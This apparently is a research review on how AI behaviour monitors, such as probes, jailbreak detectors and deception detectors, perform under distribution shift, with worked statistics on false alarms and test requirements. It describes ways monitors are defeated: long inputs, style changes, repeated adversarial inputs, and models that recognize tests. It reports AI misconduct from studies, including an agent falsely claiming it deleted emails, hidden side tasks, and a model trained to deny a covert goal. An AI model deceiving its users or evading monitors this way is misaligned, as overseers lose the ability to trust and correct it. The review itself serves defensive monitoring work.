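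Plaut also accepts that people may answer too slowly and that a misaligned agent might avoid asking. He intends the approach to train agents to be cautious and doesn't expect it to catch an agent that is trying to evade supervision.

### Abstaining instead of asking

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round, the agent either abstains and earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial for one familiar input, and its average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

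Standard bandit algorithms try every option at least once, which can be ruinous when a mistake cannot be undone. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, a single blind trial can have an infinite expected loss. But an algorithm that avoids such trials may never learn. Suppose that in a run of T rounds every input is at distance T from the familiar one, and the policy might either earn 1 or lose LT − 1 each time. Trying it once may lose about as much as the whole run could earn, while never trying it may forgo T rewards, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

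Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary at distance ln T from the familiar input, about 14 for a million rounds, and always abstains beyond it. It divides the space inside into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there. The inputs must be i.i.d. from a fixed distribution. The regret is then of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs beyond the boundary),

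which grows more slowly than T. For n = 1 and a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million, and the algorithm's bound does not improve on that until about 24 million rounds.

The agent still learns by making mistakes inside the boundary, and a single mistake there may cause a loss of about 14L. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in the strictest sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. They also leave drifting inputs to future work. If a company's new AI agent produced only inputs beyond the boundary, the algorithm would abstain every time, which would be safe but useless. Abstaining can also be dangerous, as when a surgical robot stops halfway through an operation.

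### What a clean test record shows

A company could instead stop the monitor from learning, test it thoroughly and rely on the results. If the monitor fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

This equals 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. To claim a rate below one in a million, the company needs about 3 million trials without a failure, which would take 125 days at 1,000 trials an hour. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

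The 95% is a property of the test. A monitor whose failure rate is exactly one in a million trials has a 5% chance of passing, so if a company tests 20 such monitors, one will pass on average.

The requirement is even harder to meet for the 8,000 irreversible actions in a million. A 99% chance of making no error on any of them requires an error rate of about one in 800,000, and confirming that rate takes 2.4 million error-free trials on irreversible actions alone. The company would need 300 million actions, or 34 years of ordinary use, to collect that many trials.

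A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, then after t clean trials the chance that the next s are also clean is (t + 1)/(t + s + 1). A million clean trials therefore give only a 50% chance that the next million will be clean, and raising that chance to 99% would take about 99 million clean trials.

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10^(−9) per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement directly prompted their earlier work. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running at once. In that earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability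 for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they observe that requirements for critical software are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that software in the most critical roles usually lacks rigorous evidence of meeting them.

Adding a backup doesn't remove the difficulty. If two monitors each fail independently once in 1,000 trials, they fail together once in a million. But testing whether they fail together that rarely takes another three million trials. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, likewise conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, including fault-tolerant software, which is designed to keep working when part of it fails.

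### When deployment differs from testing

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that each input is as likely in testing as in use. Suppose instead that deployment makes some inputs more common, but no group of inputs becomes more than C times as likely as it was in testing. The inputs on which the monitor fails are one such group, so

failure rate in deployment ≤ C × failure rate in testing ≤ 3C/n.

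With three million clean trials and C = 1,000, the bound rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, which allows an average of 1,000 failures in a million actions. The failure rate can reach this bound. If the monitor fails on every command in a rare file format and on no others, and that format made up one in a million test cases but a new AI agent uses it once in every 1,000 commands, the failure rate is exactly one in a thousand. The company would need three billion clean trials to bring the bound back to one in a million.

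The condition on C is the same as σ-smoothness relative to the test distribution, with σ = 1/C. Mentor methods that rely on smoothness also have weaker guarantees when σ is small. For n = 1, L = 1, a million rounds and σ = 0.001, Plaut and colleagues' bound on the added risk of catastrophe is far above 100%, ignoring constants. This problem does not arise for a class of finite Littlestone dimension, because the guarantee then does not require smoothness.

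A company can rarely check C before deployment. A group of inputs with a probability of one in ten million has only a 26% chance of appearing in three million trials. If deployment makes that group 1,000 times as likely, it appears about once in 10,000 actions. The company would notice the change within a day or so, but by then the monitor might already have failed on one of them. An attacker can make C even larger by finding one input that the monitor misjudges and sending it repeatedly.

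If deployment reaches inputs that testing could never have produced, no finite C exists, so there is no bound. The monitor may fail on all of those inputs, and its test record can't be used to estimate how common they will be. The bound also fails under real drift, even if every input is as common as before, because the monitor now fails on a different set of inputs than it did when the company tested it.

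Supervision during testing may make the trials unrepresentative. Plaut argues that moving from supervised to unsupervised conditions is a critical distribution shift, because an agent that pretends to be aligned may behave well only while it is supervised. If every trial is supervised and the agent can tell, three million clean trials set no limit on how often it will misbehave without supervision.

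## How do monitors of AI behaviour perform outside their training data?

A monitor's test results are informative only if the test resembles the monitor's later use. Several research groups have trained monitors on one kind of data and tested them on another to measure how they perform when the data change. Whether the results are good enough depends on how rare harmful behaviour is.

### The arithmetic of rare events

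Suppose only 10 of the million actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions at a false-positive rate of 1%. It then raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is true. At 1,000 actions an hour, reviewers receive about ten false alarms an hour and a true one every four or five days. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, reviewers must spend about 50 minutes of every hour checking alarms, day and night.

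In general, the share of alarms that are true is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Better detection hardly changes the result here, since catching all ten harmful actions would add only one true alarm. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be true, it would have to fall to about nine in a million. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate takes more than 300,000 harmless test cases without a single false alarm.

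Most studies of monitors instead emphasize the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged at every threshold. As with the anomaly detectors, the area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one.

The AUROC does not depend on how common harm is, so it is the same whether ten or 100,000 of the million actions are harmful. It also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, although most are far too high to use. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything beyond that point, has an AUROC of 0.99. A second monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases without any false alarms, and does no better than chance on the rest, has an AUROC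 of 0.95. If ten of the million actions are harmful, the second monitor is far more useful, because the first would raise about 10,000 false alarms before catching any of them.

### Longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's researchers trained most of the probes for detecting cyberattack requests only on short inputs and set the thresholds on short validation data. They then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

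| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, with learned weights for tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected design, using the highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over all tokens, which dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of an input of 900,000 tokens. Using the highest token score avoids dilution but causes more false alarms. If an ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token 59% of the time. The selected design averages over short windows of text and takes the highest average,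 which limits both problems.

A company that watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the attention probe's failure. The probe flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but none of the long harmless ones, so it would have seemed to improve.

The selected design missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such attacks, and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor, missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively. The researchers selected their design after comparing 13 probes on these test sets, so its results may slightly overstate its performance.

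Training an attention probe on long inputs reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. This approach also requires developers to know which change to prepare for. Developers can instead use the probe for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

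### Changes of style

Changing how a model writes can also defeat a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and a probe learned to distinguish the two using the model's activations. On answers in an ordinary style, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

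Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a child and a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. Kumar attributes the drop to the probes having relied on superficial features of the answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so they change these features more.

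A new probe for the largest model was trained on four of the styles as well as ordinary answers, and it averaged 0.983 on the other four styles. Kumar attributes the original failure to narrow training data, but most of the improvement came from reading layer 34 of the network instead of layer 27. A probe trained only on ordinary answers averaged 0.485 on those same four styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would have had little reason to prefer layer 34, because probes at both layers were almost perfect on them.

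It is also unclear whether the probes detected deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes distinguished these cases from honest ones about as well as they distinguished real lies. They may have learned only to recognize when a model has been told to lie, in which case they might miss an agent that deceives on its own initiative.

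The same probes often failed on other kinds of deception. When Kumar tested the largest model's probe on cases in which the model contradicted its own apparent beliefs, the AUROC was 0.147, meaning that the probe gave the honest answer the higher deception score in about 85% of pairs of honest and deceptive answers.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Sometimes a monitor still ranks cases well, but its threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five detectors for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) on four language models and 12 kinds of jailbreak. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth flags improbable text.

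Researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated collection called Dolly. When they applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users, a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On another collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

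The small calibration set does not explain these results. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could plausibly raise the false-positive rate only to about 9%. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when they calibrated it on equally few prompts from real users.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but it also reduced detection. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across the 12 kinds of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its apparent success had depended on thresholds that also flagged far too many harmless prompts.

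These averages combine very different results for different attacks. One attack, SAA, adds a specially chosen string of characters to a request. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% setting. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so a small change in the threshold could determine whether it missed most of the attacks or caught them all. The simple detector of improbable text caught every SAA prompt on both models, even at the 1% setting.

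Adding examples of a known attack can improve detection of that attack, but it sometimes worsens detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA also fell. All of these tests used published attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the detector would probably evade it more often.

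### Detection when false alarms must be rare

Detection can fall sharply as the allowed false-positive rate gets smaller. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. The agents faced pressures such as a corrupted file or a notice from a supposed authority, and a language model judged whether each agent's report misled the user. In one task, an agent ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, but reported deleting every email it was supposed to.

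Zhang and colleagues then replayed the records through another language model and used its activations to train probes. On real records from Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all 37 runs that contained false claims at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 56.8% of them at 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The table compares this probe with two of the jailbreak detectors and with a combined probe that is also meant to detect omissions and evasive wording.

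| Monitor | Study | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for false claims | Zhang and colleagues | 0.979 | 18.9% | 100% |
| MTK on Llama 3 | Tehabsim and colleagues | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Combined deception probe | Zhang and colleagues | 0.943 | 17.9% | 74.4% |
| Linear jailbreak probe on Llama 3 | Tehabsim and colleagues | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |

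At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor with the lowest AUROC catches more than twice as much as any of the others. Its average of 41.6% was also the highest of any detector of internal signals at that rate in the jailbreak study.

The figures for the deception probes are uncertain because there were so few positive cases. Catching 7 of 37 runs is consistent with a true detection rate from about 10% to 34%. The false-positive rate is also measured per turn, while the detection rate is per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length. A company that could tolerate false alarms in only 1% of honest runs would need a stricter threshold, and would probably catch even fewer deceptive runs.

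### A more favourable result

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show in *Telling FIBS* that probes can transfer well to very different data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most are fairly simple conversations, many built from existing datasets. They tested the resulting probes on long runs in which AI agents did legitimate computer work, sometimes with instructions to also complete a hidden side task.

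After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores. If the agent has begun a hidden task, the probe should give "No" a higher falsehood score than "Yes".

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two benchmarks. The strongest language-model monitors, which read the agents' actions but not their private reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did.

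The probes kept improving as the researchers added training data, up to the full dataset. This is good evidence that varied training data can help a probe perform well under new conditions. More complex probes, which combine information from many tokens and layers, also did much better than linear ones on Kimi K3, though not on every model.

The experiment does not show that a company could maintain the 1% false-positive rate in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the test data, at the score that 1% of the harmless steps exceeded. This guaranteed the 1% rate on those data, but the jailbreak study shows that a threshold set on other data can fail badly. They also asked a more specific question on BashArena because less specific ones caused false positives in its long runs. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

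### Monitors with guaranteed false-alarm rates

A statistical guarantee could replace trust in a particular threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a method for stopping AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. Another model, the verifier, scores each step of the agent's work. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The method works as follows:

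1. Collect past runs whose outcomes are known, and divide them into two groups.
2. Use one group to estimate, at each step, how much more probable the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones.
3. For each successful run in the other group, record the highest value that this ratio reaches.
4. Set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen confidence, at most a share α of successful runs will ever exceed it.

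If the ratio were exact, it would be a test martingale, and a threshold of 1/α would be enough by Ville's inequality. This isn't guaranteed for an estimated ratio, so the method uses the recorded maximums instead. With them, the guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, provided that past and future successful runs are i.i.d.

The guaranteed rates held on all six datasets of mathematical problems and question-answering tasks. A version that relied on Ville's inequality violated its guarantee on four of them, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios. On one dataset, with a target of 40%, the full method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones. Applying a 40% cut-off to the verifier's raw scores stopped 60% of successful runs.

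Even a verifier with perfectly calibrated scores would not provide this control. Suppose it correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% probability of success and the remaining 1% a 50% probability. Stopping only the runs with a probability below 1% would still stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

Strict targets require a lot of data. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues recommend for their experiments, a 1% target needs at least 765 successful runs in the third step. With fewer, the method never stops a run.

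The guarantee held when the calibration and test data came from the same source, which is its main assumption. The researchers ensured this by randomly dividing each dataset into calibration and test runs, and they repeated the split 50 times. The results do not show whether the guarantee would hold if a company installed a new agent or assigned a different kind of task. In Leong's earlier test of safety classifiers, coverage fell far below its target after the prompts changed.

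The experiments also tested the method on wrong answers rather than harmful behaviour. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest applying it to unsafe runs, and note that it could limit missed detections instead of false alarms if successful and failed runs swapped roles. A company would then need hundreds of recorded failures to set a strict limit, but it would hope never to have that many cases of serious misconduct.

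### Models that recognize tests

In most of these studies, the researchers induced the misconduct by telling models to lie, giving agents hidden tasks or putting them under pressure. Spontaneous misconduct may look different, and it may not appear in tests at all if models can tell they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognize tests and misbehave less when they do. Developers may then have few realistic examples for testing their monitors.

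In an experiment that illustrates the difficulty, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer a company's enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, the model behaved as it had before this training. A probe with a 2% false-positive rate caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal when the system prompt described the user as a free customer.

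The researchers suggest that, in the free-tier role, the model may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe had nothing to detect. A developer who tested only free accounts would have found no problem at any threshold. A model that behaves differently in tests could create the same gap with no label as obvious as the customer's tier.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning also face the problem that this reasoning may reveal less from one model to the next. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra raises the issue of reduced monitorability, meaning that misconduct becomes harder to detect from what a model writes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point to several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on models' reasoning during training. A monitor that worked well on an earlier model's reasoning therefore needs retesting when the company installs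 a successor.

### What a good test includes

A company that wants to know how well its monitor will work when the data change should keep entire kinds of change out of development. For example, if it plans to test the monitor on unfamiliar writing styles, it should not use those styles to choose the monitor's design, layer or training settings. Otherwise, the test measures how well the developers adapted the monitor to those styles, and the monitor may later face a different kind of change. The company should also report results separately for each kind of change and attack, because a monitor with a good average may still almost never catch one of the attacks.

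The company should fix the threshold before the test, using recent harmless cases from actual use, and then measure the false-positive rate on later cases. It can base the target rate on how many false alarms its reviewers have time to check. If they can check 100 per million actions, the rate must be at most 0.01%. Confirming this takes about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. The main test sets in the jailbreak study had 500 harmless prompts each, so one false alarm changed the measured rate by 0.2 percentage points.

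The labels should be new and should come from a random sample of all recent actions. Old labels cannot show that the monitor has started missing harmful actions in a new way. If a language model supplies the labels, people should check some of them. The sample will contain few harmful actions, so the company will also have to stage some. It should report those results separately from the results on real traffic.

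Random choices in building a monitor can also affect its performance. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 random seeds, which determined its stored examples, among other things. For each language model, the published seed gave the best or second-best average AUROC. Testing several versions of a monitor and reporting all the results shows how much of its performance may be due to luck.

Finally, the test should report how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues do this for failing agents. On a set of mathematical problems with a 30% target, their method stopped unsuccessful runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. For harmful behaviour, the company should count from the first harmful action and include reviewers' response time. A monitor that flags nine of an agent's ten harmful actions has a detection rate of 90%,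 but its alarms come too late if the action it misses is the first one and deletes the only copy of a database.
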